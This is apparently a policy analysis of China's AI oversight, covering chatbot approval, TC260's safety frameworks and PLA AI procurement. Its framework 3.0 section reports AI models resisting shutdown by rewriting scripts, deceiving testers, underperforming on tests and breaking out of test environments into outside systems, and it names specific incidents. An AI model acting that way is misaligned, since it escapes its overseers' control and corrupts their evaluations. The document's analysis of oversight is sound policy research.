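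The start-up then sends its results to the provincial cyberspace office and gives regulators access to the model before launch so they can run their own checks. Both the provincial office and the national CAC have to approve. The 2021 algorithm rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete file, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for the wider review of a generative model. A company that goes through several rounds of questions could wait for months.

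The Measures also contain no procedure for a service that fails. In practice the start-up would correct its data or filters and try again, and it could not lawfully open the chatbot to the public until it passed. If it launched anyway, officials could issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service. The CAC's public lists name only the services that passed, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether regulators have ever held back a model for being too capable.

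Once approved, the start-up must display the model's name and filing number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing, and another 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filings was 302 at the end of 2024 and 988 at the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC approved about 20 services a month in 2024 and about 64 a month between July and October 2026, so the filing system isn't holding down the number of products.

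According to the same announcement, the CAC recorded a change to the filing of only one service in September and October. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that, so most upgrades apparently either need no new filing or go through without a public notice. If they need no new filing, a company could pass the test with a modest model and later run the same chatbot on a much stronger one.

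### What the rules do not reach

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore do not cover a frontier training run of any size until someone offers the resulting model to the public. They also do not cover a model that a company keeps for its own engineers, even if they use it to build the next one. Loss of control could begin during this internal use.

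The exemption ends once a company offers the model to the public. The rules on training data then apply even to work it did earlier, and inspectors can demand an explanation of where the data came from. It is less clear how the rules apply to open-weight models, because the Measures regulate services and don't mention developers that only publish a model. But the big Chinese developers usually also run a public chatbot, which brings them under the rules.

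The Measures don't mention the armed forces either. A PLA unit that runs a model on its own network isn't offering a service to the public, and the Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission. The civilian filing system wouldn't stop a company from supplying the PLA with a model that the CAC had never tested or had rejected.

Ethics review extends to laboratory research. Rules from 2023 require institutions doing sensitive research to set up ethics committees. They also require outside experts to re-review some projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems where health or safety is at stake. China has since added trial measures specifically for AI. Ethics review is in principle the best existing basis for overseeing unreleased research, but the committee usually belongs to the institution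 whose project it is reviewing, and the 2023 rules set no threshold for computing power or general capability.

Little else in the Chinese rules appears to cap a model's capability. The Interim Measures encourage work on algorithms, chips and computing infrastructure. In October 2026 the government consulted on changes to its catalogue of restricted technology exports and introduced interim registration for related exports, according to a list of Chinese AI policies kept by zh-ai-community. Such controls can keep technology in China, but they don't limit what Chinese companies build at home.

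### Enforcement by campaign

Chinese internet regulators often enforce rules through campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). They announce a theme, remove a great deal of material over a few months and publish the totals. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first phase of a national campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents.

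The city of Beijing's figures for 2026 give a better idea of what regulators target. Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026) reported that, in a campaign against abuses of AI applications, the city's regulators took action against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed 92,800 pieces of content. The city had 259 filed models at the time, and its leading models had more than two billion registered users. The totals include no frontier developer that had to withdraw a model or stop training one. This is weak evidence that regulators never give such orders, since they may do so in private, but the figures show what officials count as success.

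City officials gave those figures while presenting ten measures to speed up the development of agents. Lin Jianhua, a deputy head of Beijing's planning commission, also said the city would support models that learn while in use and evolve on their own, and would keep "breaking through" the upper limit of intelligence. The city's industrial policy therefore promotes self-improving models, which many safety researchers would put among the first things to slow down.

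Campaigns suit a government that wants quick, visible results, but they would work much less well for a slowdown agreement. A foreign government would want steady inspection of a few large companies, while a campaign mostly produces long lists of small offenders.

### A general AI law, still without a draft

China has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed on 4 November. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, had promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation.

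Officials have made similar promises before. In 2023 the State Council planned to send a draft AI law to the legislature, and in May 2024 it said the law was under preparation. Two months later an official at the legislature indicated that lawmakers would proceed step by step, relying on existing rules and small statutes. Chambers describes a turn away from a single comprehensive law. But in March 2026 the legislature's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to a summary of his speech in MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May the State Council put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year. In July the NDRC's spokesman said work on the law would speed up, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

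None of this had produced an AI bill by early November. The legislature's leaders met on 4 November to settle which drafts would go forward. The items Xinhua listed in its report of the meeting included laws on water, Antarctica and cross-border corruption. The only item on AI was an agreement, awaiting ratification, to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Scholars have proposed national AI laws, including one that CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, but these proposals have no official standing. Local legislatures are further along. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, describes drafts in Jiangsu, Guangdong, Hangzhou and several other places as trial runs for a national law. All the drafts have "promotion" of the industry in their titles, but they contain firmer safety clauses than the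 local laws of 2022. The Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou drafts, for example, would require providers of generative AI to review content and prepare for emergencies. The drafts keep the 2022 laws' requirement to assess high-risk uses in advance, and those from Nanjing and Hangzhou would let companies test uncertain new technology within set limits.

Liaowang also connects these drafts to recent industry reports of agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training, which it says make human control more urgent. As a remedy, it describes a duty to explain. Under Jiangsu's draft, for example, a person affected by an algorithm's decision in medicine, finance or the courts could demand an understandable explanation. This right would help a patient or a borrower but would do nothing about an agent misbehaving in a laboratory.

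The NDRC plans legislation on data, algorithms and computing power. Wang spoke of *guaranteeing* these inputs, so the aim is to secure their supply, although an English summary can make the plan look like the start of a limit on training.

### Whether approval could become a brake

China regulates public chatbots more strictly than the United States does, a point often raised against the claim that it is racing ahead without restraint. A Chinese developer has to satisfy two levels of government before launch, whereas OpenAI needed no federal approval to release ChatGPT. Chinese rules are also much stricter about what a model may say. But they mostly regulate speech and consumer products. The binding rules barely address the questions that a slowdown raises: how large a training run may be, what abilities should stop a release, and who checks a model that only its developer uses. China has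 also not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, as The Straits Times notes, although Chinese standards do allow outside safety assessments.

The CAC could still use the approval system to slow some things down quickly, since it could stop issuing filing numbers without a new law. Chinese regulators similarly froze approvals of new video games for about nine months in 2018 and again from mid-2021. The CAC could also tighten requirements selectively, by adding tests for hacking or biological weapons to the question bank, or by requiring a new filing whenever a model became much more capable. TC260 has already named hacking and biological weapons as dangers, and the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework discusses them at greater length.

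But a freeze of this kind would hurt the wrong companies. The Hangzhou start-up would have no product, while a leading developer would keep its approved chatbot and the income from it, and could still train models in private, sell abroad or supply the state. The lack of new releases would slowly reduce the developer's money for training, but state funding could make up the loss.

To limit development itself, the Chinese government would need to know which companies are training which models. The obvious way to find out is to require companies to report large training runs and to back this with inspections of data centres, but the rules so far include neither. A secret instruction might be enough to make the companies stop, because there are few of them and the Party has ways of reaching them without a statute. Such an instruction would not satisfy the US government, which would have no filing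 number, published threshold or inspection record to check it against.

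## The Party's 2024 decision on AI safety oversight and the risk frameworks that followed

On 18 July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for AI oversight in its Third Plenum resolution, a 60-item reform programme that also covers subjects such as bankruptcy law and childbirth subsidies. The binding rules still give the state no system for overseeing a frontier model before its release.

### The sentence and its neighbours

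In the official English text of the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), the leadership undertakes to strengthen cybersecurity and to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The sentence comes at the end of item 51, on public security, in a section on national security. The rest of the item covers emergencies, natural disasters, accidents at work, food and drugs, and biosafety, and for each of these the Central Committee promises to improve or strengthen something that already exists. AI is the only area where it promises a new system, even though the CAC's measures on generative AI had been in force for almost a year. The drafters evidently didn't regard those measures as the oversight they had in mind.

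Sheehan reads the line as being about public safety because of the hazards mentioned around it. The resolution also deals with generative AI separately, in its section on culture, beside the management of online news and public opinion. The drafters would hardly have needed both passages if the sentence in item 51 were only about censorship. Against the public safety reading, the AI clause shares its sentence with cybersecurity, which in China includes a good deal of content control, and the next item covers neighbourhood-level Party work, population management and organised crime.

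AI also appears almost 30 pages earlier, in item 8, as one of eight strategic industries whose development the state will promote. The same item promises a mechanism for increasing the funding of "industries of the future". Item 8 and the passage on AI oversight don't refer to each other, so the text doesn't tell officials which to put first if the two conflict. The section on the armed forces doesn't mention AI. That omission proves little, because drafters carefully removed "military-civil fusion" from public plans, but nothing in the resolution suggests that the new oversight would extend to the PLA.

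The resolution requires the Party to complete all of its reform tasks by 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic.

In *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, Xi went through the draft for the committee's members. He mentioned only two measures from item 51, emergency response and AI oversight, and left out food, drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. Therefore, someone in the senior leadership thought the AI line important. Xi put it under the heading "Balancing development and security imperatives" but did not describe the danger. He led the drafting group, and two of its three deputy heads, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, head the Party commissions that the CAC and MOST serve.

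The Party's study guide for officials is more explicit. The Economist reported in August 2024 that the guide rejects growth at the expense of safety, calls for regulation before harm occurs, and connects AI with the fate of all mankind. That last phrase is unlikely to refer to censorship. The guide is only teaching material, though, and doesn't assign any ministry a task or a budget.

### Three versions of one framework

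TC260, the standards committee whose tests the CAC uses for chatbots, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, less than eight weeks after the plenum. Both DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, give the framework's purpose as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The committee had therefore probably started work before the plenum, and the resolution gave that work more political weight.

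New versions of the framework followed in September 2025 and September 2026, each timed for the national cybersecurity week. All three versions are guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow them. They classify the risks of AI, suggest technical responses and divide responsibility among developers, service providers, users and the government.

Foreign readers have paid most attention to the passages on loss of control. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the 2024 version did not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. In 2025 TC260 added that this might begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing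 loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later linked the principle to threats to human survival and the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

The third version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The table compares it with the earlier two. It also draws on SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and on an interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television programme republished by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网.

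| Point | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Risks within the technology and risks from its use | Adds wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics | Keeps all three; gives agents and robots their own headings |
| Loss of control | A future AI might copy itself and seek power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Self-improvement already visible; models reported to resist shutdown and deceive testers |
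| Principle on loss of control | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Kept, with the behaviour of agents as a prominent risk |
| Grading of risks | None | Introduced | By setting, level of intelligence and scale of use |
| Legal force | None | None | None |

The biggest change in version 3.0, from 2026, is that it no longer treats loss of control only as a future danger. Under the ordinary heading of model safety, it warns that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In examples it cites from industry reports, some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others deliberately did worse when they noticed a test. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

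The last example closely matches the July 2026 incident in which agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although TC260 names no company. If the drafters had that case in mind, they added it within two months. The problem isn't only American, since Reuters also reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past a British government test environment in August.

In the preface, TC260 says AI is already showing a tendency to accelerate itself, with models optimising themselves and improving recursively, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Americans who want a slowdown have similar worries, but the framework doesn't propose one. Its opening principles put promoting innovation first, and it recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision and make mistakes.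 It also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks, a goal that Chinese diplomats could take into talks without accepting any limit on development.

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi spoke there of risks China hadn't met before and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The framework's 2026 principle on loss of control repeats that call almost word for word, so the leadership's wording reached the technical guidance in less than 18 months. At the same session Xi also wanted a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, so oversight and acceleration were again parts of one programme.

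The word *anquan* also covers more in version 3.0 than a Western safety researcher would expect. TC260's list of risks within the technology includes not only flaws in chips and software but also "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies, which clearly refers to the United States. By the framework's definitions, then, American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, and the natural remedy is for China to build up its own chip industry faster.

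### From guidance to tests

Although the framework is voluntary, it can still affect companies. Wen, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, and that customers may have more trust in companies that follow it. Its use by regulators matters more, because a company that needs the CAC's approval for its chatbot has good reason to respect a text written under the CAC's direction.

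Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that helped draft version 3.0, described to state media a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, Li's collaborator Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that regular specialist testing was still missing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrails stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, for example, and are one of the most basic protections.

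Open-weight models make the gap harder to close. TC260 notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that its developer can't fix every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't audit their safety rules. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a fuller copy of the same television interview, version 3.0 also lists prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. These prohibitions apply to users, whom a regulator can't easily find, whereas a requirement to test a model before publishing its weights would apply to a few known companies.

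The framework could gain force through technical standards. In April 2026 TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included agent safety, guardrails and the grading of AI applications by risk. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later report on agents that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The report mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another, but it also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Such standards might help contain the agents that companies sell, but they wouldn't cover an experimental model that only its developer uses unless regulators extended them to research.

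### Who does the work

TC260 belongs to the national standards system and works under the CAC's guidance. An institute under MIIT runs its secretariat, and its experts come from companies, universities and state laboratories. For version 3.0 of the framework, it brought in two of the CAC's institutes along with other research bodies and companies, according to the release notice on Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). TC260 can't fine anyone or order a company to stop. Its influence comes from writing the tests that regulators use, and it would set any pass mark for dangerous capabilities.

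China's AI safety work involves a mix of institutions, as the leadership of a new working group on safety standards shows. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from government institutes: the national computer emergency team, an MIIT institute, a research institute of the police ministry and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western researchers have long linked to the MSS. Zhou's laboratory has published its own scheme of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous models, and at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring mutual recognition of test results with other countries. Three of the vice-chairs' institutes are concerned with policing or cybersecurity. Their representatives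 may well share Zhou's interest in hacking by AI, but they have less reason to share the rest of his agenda.

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published safety commitments that 17 companies initially signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their safety work. Earlier that year, as Lee notes, Zhipu had been the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the international commitments made in Seoul, so the domestic pledge reached much more of the industry.

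The AIIA is closely tied to MIIT through its secretariat, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is MIIT's research institute. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Yu presented an expanded version of the commitments in Shanghai in July 2025. According to IT Home, it added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, and CAICT was to follow it up through disclosure and testing. The pledge remains voluntary, and neither the alliance nor CAICT can punish a company for breaking it. MIIT could presumably put pressure on a company that did, though its main interest is in the industry's growth.

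CAICT's testing has produced modest results so far. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, found that CAICT's safety benchmark included questions on power-seeking and hostility to humanity. But the May 2025 update contained results only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In a later CAICT report, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. Neither publication reported whether the models sought power, which was the result relevant to loss of control.

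China's closest equivalent to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Its Chinese name, which means "research network", describes it more accurately. Existing institutions such as CAICT and Tsinghua University supply its people, and it has no power to inspect a company or demand a model for testing. These institutions get much of their money from public sources, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of it pays for AI safety. A senior official from an NDRC centre spoke at the network's session in Shanghai, which fits what Sheehan's contacts say about the NDRC's authority over the network.

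The network may already be losing its role abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the World AI Cooperation Organization will replace it as China's main body for AI safety work abroad. Version 3.0 partly supports this, because its principle on international cooperation names the new organisation as an authoritative platform. An intergovernmental body would have more diplomatic standing than a network of researchers, but it might not have engineers who can test a frontier model.

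### Growing concern or Party control

Sheehan argued soon after the plenum that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment studied version 2.0 of the framework and found more concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. It described the framework as an account of how the risks are understood by "technical experts and policy advisers", a narrower group than the leadership. Concordia AI sees the same trend. One of its briefs from September 2026 is headlined "China’s AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". AIxBio refers to the use of AI to create biological dangers.

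Colville of the China Media Project, by contrast, judges Chinese safety pledges by the political content rules that companies must meet. Lee comes close to this view, arguing that a Chinese developer usually has more to fear from producing politically sensitive output than from crossing a future capability threshold. Lee adds that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results.

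Much of the evidence fits both accounts, because a government would write more rules and ask for human control whether it feared rogue AI or dissent. The frameworks are harder to explain by fear of dissent, because they discuss models that disable their shutdown scripts or hide their abilities from testers, which is of no use to a censor. TC260 has also made its warnings more specific each year, as models became more capable.

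Bureaucratic interest could also explain some of this. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC maintains its influence over AI through TC260's annual updates. An agency with that aim would want new risks to write about every September, even if its superiors were not worried. That motive may explain the number of versions, but it explains less well why recursive self-improvement appears in the preface, ahead of matters the CAC already regulates.

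The sceptics have better evidence on how highly officials rank the danger. AI Safety in China summarised a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but made this a medium-to-low priority because it judged loss of control unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A danger that criminals can exploit now usually gets money and staff before one that may come later. The ranking predates version 3.0 and the incidents it describes, so officials may since have changed their minds.

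The two accounts lead to different predictions about how officials will treat a model that is politically obedient but dangerous in other ways. If concern about loss of control has real influence, the CAC should at some point delay such a model, or TC260 should set a pass mark for hacking, deception or self-replication. CAICT should publish its results on power-seeking, good or bad. Officials should also want to see models that companies use only internally, which don't concern censors because nobody outside the company can talk to them. If the control account is right, the tests for political content will keep getting stricter while the other risks stay in guidance documents.

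By late 2026 the record was closer to the second prediction. China had a working approval system for public chatbots, three versions of the framework, new guidelines on agents and a standards group whose chair took frontier risks seriously. Concordia AI, which has no official powers, ran a public monitor of frontier risks and reported in August that several models had crossed a key threshold. No regulator had published a limit for dangerous capabilities or announced that it had held back a model because of them. The oversight system that the Central Committee ordered in 2024 may still be in development, since its deadline is 2029. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would by 2029 be able to complete vastly longer tasks than any TC260 considered when it wrote version 3.0.

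## What the Chinese military has tried to buy and what its writers fear, 2023 to 2026

China's AI safety frameworks don't bind the PLA, which keeps most of its AI plans secret. But its units advertise many purchases openly, partly to attract suppliers they don't already know. Officers and defence engineers also discuss AI in Chinese journals, where they admit problems that leaders rarely mention in speeches.

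The military issuing the notices is in a hurry to try AI, but many of the articles are by people who doubt it will work in battle. Those doubts could delay a weapon for years without giving anyone a reason to want slower progress in frontier AI.

### Who wins the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) provides the best count of the PLA's suppliers. The CSET researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 winning organisations and examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies.

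Close to three-quarters of those 338 (243) were companies that declare no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of the 243 were founded after 2010.

State-owned companies still got most of the money. Their contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for companies without declared state ownership. The latter received about a quarter of the total known value of the three groups' contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, a conglomerate that once shared a laboratory with Baidu, won 90 contracts.

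McFaul and colleagues call companies without declared state ownership "nontraditional vendors", but not all of them are newcomers. The researchers relied on what companies say about themselves, and accept that many almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, and its owners include executives of iFlytek, which has long supplied China's surveillance programmes. Nontraditional vendors' share of all contracts is probably also smaller than their share in open notices, because secret work tends to go to suppliers that already have clearance.

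McFaul and colleagues see signs of real competition, since companies without declared state ownership won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for and state-owned companies won 63 percent. That comparison is shaky, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so many of the losers are missing. The growth in awards is easier to trust. The PLA published 1,039 of them between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent. (The study gives 16 percent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

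The sums are small for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 awards with a published value totaled $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000.

### What the units asked for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied requests for bids, in which military units describe what they want, because the later award notices often reveal little about the product. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, translated them with an OpenAI model, and then read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and left most robots and vehicles for later work.

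They didn't count the requests by purpose, because many were vague or covered several tasks. They also didn't identify which requests need the most capable models, but readers can roughly infer this from the tasks.

| Purpose | Examples of what PLA units wanted | Would a better frontier model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Forecasts of unrest from news and social media; control of more than 80 aircraft at once | Yes for reading and summarising, less for controlling aircraft |
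| Sensing | Tracking of underwater objects by sonar; predictions of tides, fog and sea temperature | Little, since this depends on sensor data and specialised models |
| Targeting | Recognition of ships and camouflaged people; better homing for torpedoes | Little, for the same reason |
| Cyber | Detection of back doors; decoys that trap intruders; stress tests of encryption | Yes, especially for finding and exploiting flaws |
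| Influence | A "fake sample library" of video, audio and text in at least ten languages | Somewhat, though existing models already write and translate well |

Many of the requests targeted American strengths. Units repeatedly asked for help finding submarines, an area where the United States has an advantage that would matter in a war over Taiwan. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also hopes that AI decision support will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

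Most budgets were small, and contractors often had only three to six months to deliver. A supplier could not develop a frontier model from scratch on those terms, so it would adapt an existing one to the unit's data and build an interface around it. Probasco and colleagues interpret the short deadlines as a sign of prototyping, in which the PLA tries many cheap ideas and expects a good number to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

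The PLA also makes this harder for itself. Many units considered only companies that had operated for at least three years, which ruled out the youngest start-ups. DeepSeek was founded only in 2023 and its models appear in the requests, so some units made exceptions.

The researchers' figure of 9,000 includes data collection and equipment that might run AI, such as number-plate readers and a security system with over 1,000 cameras. In some of the space requests, they couldn't tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. Other scholars can't easily check these judgements because the notices are no longer online and CSET withheld the references to individual documents.

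### DeepSeek, Qwen and sixteen Nvidia chips

In April 2026 two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which gives early results from newer notices. They found PLA units asking for language models by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, document drafting and flight path analysis. Another wanted it in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles.

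The request most relevant to frontier AI came from Anhui province in March 2025. A unit there wanted a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". The range was to include functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Small improvements in a model can matter a great deal in this field, since finding one flaw that the defender has not repaired may be enough to get in.

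PLA units also asked for the chips that run such models. McFaul and Bresnick refer to hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory sought sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars from export to China, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. A year earlier, a unit had tried to rent supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

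Sixteen H100s make a useful research cluster, but DeepSeek reported training V3, its main model of late 2024, on 2,048 chips of a similar generation. The numbers in the two models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters. DeepSeek's full-size models of the time had 671 billion, so the laboratory was planning to use much smaller ones.

Costello (2026), a study for the business-data company WireScreen, found the same demand over a longer period. It examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Drawing on that study, The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of the requests were for the A100 or the A800, a version Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The A100 came out in 2020, so by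 2025 many of these buyers were seeking a chip well behind the best available.

The procurement notices show that the PLA wants American chips, as Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* also argues. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. He has a point about the risk, since many notices require domestic technology and Chinese regulators have warned that Nvidia's products may be unsafe. According to WireScreen, American export controls have led to failed tenders and shortages but have not cut off supply. The number of chips the PLA runs is unknown.

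McFaul and Bresnick use this evidence to argue for tighter export controls. Commercial laboratories make China's most capable models and the PLA adapts them, so McFaul and Bresnick reason that whatever slows the laboratories will eventually slow the PLA. If they are right, a negotiated slowdown would eventually slow the PLA too.

### Modest tools, with an interest in better ones

Public procurement notices omit secret work, where the PLA would put its most sensitive AI projects. They also rarely show whether the PLA received the product, and CSET has no evidence on how well any of these systems perform.

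Procurement notices can also miss the use of open-weight models, because a unit that downloads DeepSeek onto its own computers has nothing to buy and so publishes no notice. Both large CSET datasets also end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad. They therefore miss the surge of military interest that followed.

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in late October 2025, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters, which saw the study in advance, found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders but couldn't verify all of those that Jamestown had seen, according to its report carried by BusinessWorld. The PLA's procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, so even dozens would be a tiny share.

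Most of the known demand is therefore for modest applied systems, built quickly from models that others have trained. The PLA wants the best Chinese models once they are available. None of the published requests that these researchers describe is for training a new frontier model, and the chips listed in them would be far too few to train one. Nothing in the notices suggests a secret programme, though one might exist.

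### What the journals admit

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) is the most detailed study of Chinese doubts about military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

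**Data.** Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still keeps some data on paper and seldom digitises it. The services struggle to share the data they have. China also has little combat data for training weapons because it has not fought a war recently. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting.

Many authors worried that neither commanders nor engineers can explain why a neural network reaches a decision. A commander may then ignore good advice, or follow bad advice because it came from a machine. Small changes to an image can fool a recognition system, and some authors doubted that AI could tell soldiers from civilians. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the authors also said that the PLA lacked good standards for the tests it could run.

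**Networks.** An AI-enabled force needs to move large amounts of data while its enemy jams its signals and attacks its computers. Several authors doubted that Chinese data links were fast or secure enough. Underwater vehicles are especially hard to reach. Other authors feared that hackers could corrupt the training data or take over a weapon.

**Escalation.** Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could make war between major powers more likely or harder to control. An unreliable warning system might mistake an exercise for an attack, and fast autonomous weapons would leave leaders less time to correct the error. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, which summarises a related article by Bresnick, reports that some Chinese experts fear such a crisis could become nuclear.

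Bresnick's finding about escalation is real but probably overstated, because he searched for articles that paired AI with words such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", and people who write about those subjects tend to worry about escalation. The study also doesn't measure how much influence these writers have. As Bresnick acknowledges, they might have no access to the PLA's best systems or to anyone who decides on them.

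The remedies these writers propose matter more for the question of speed. To make up for missing data, they want better simulations, algorithms that learn from fewer examples and partnerships with commercial companies. Some recommend giving machines more autonomy when communications are likely to fail, so that a drone can carry on without its operator. At least one urges caution in applying military AI, but the writers generally favour developing it because they see it as China's best chance of winning a future war.

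### Who should command, and with whose judgement

Bresnick's articles all predate the boom in generative AI, and some of the old complaints no longer apply to language models, which can read messy documents and work with little specialised data. But these models have new problems, including invented facts and answers that change from one attempt to the next.

The Jamestown Foundation describes a debate over DeepSeek inside China's defence establishment. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at aircraft design institutes support its use. They like that it needs little computing power and can run on Huawei's chips, which would free the PLA from American suppliers. One group said it could help electronic-warfare units combine radar, satellite and drone data quickly enough to change tactics during a fight.

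Writers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy were less impressed. They considered R1 too large for small drones. They thought V3 was more compact but sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The two models have the same number of parameters, so either the academy's writers or Jamestown, in summarising their work, seems to have confused V3 with a smaller model. Other defence researchers found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce on a strained network. They also thought many of the tests were too small to prove much.

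Even supporters of DeepSeek usually add that humans must keep authority over it. They worry about long chains of automated reasoning that no officer can follow, particularly when someone may die. For security, they propose layers of verification, watermarks that trace an output's source, and stricter login checks. These measures might stop a leak or a forged order, but they would do little to prevent a loss of control.

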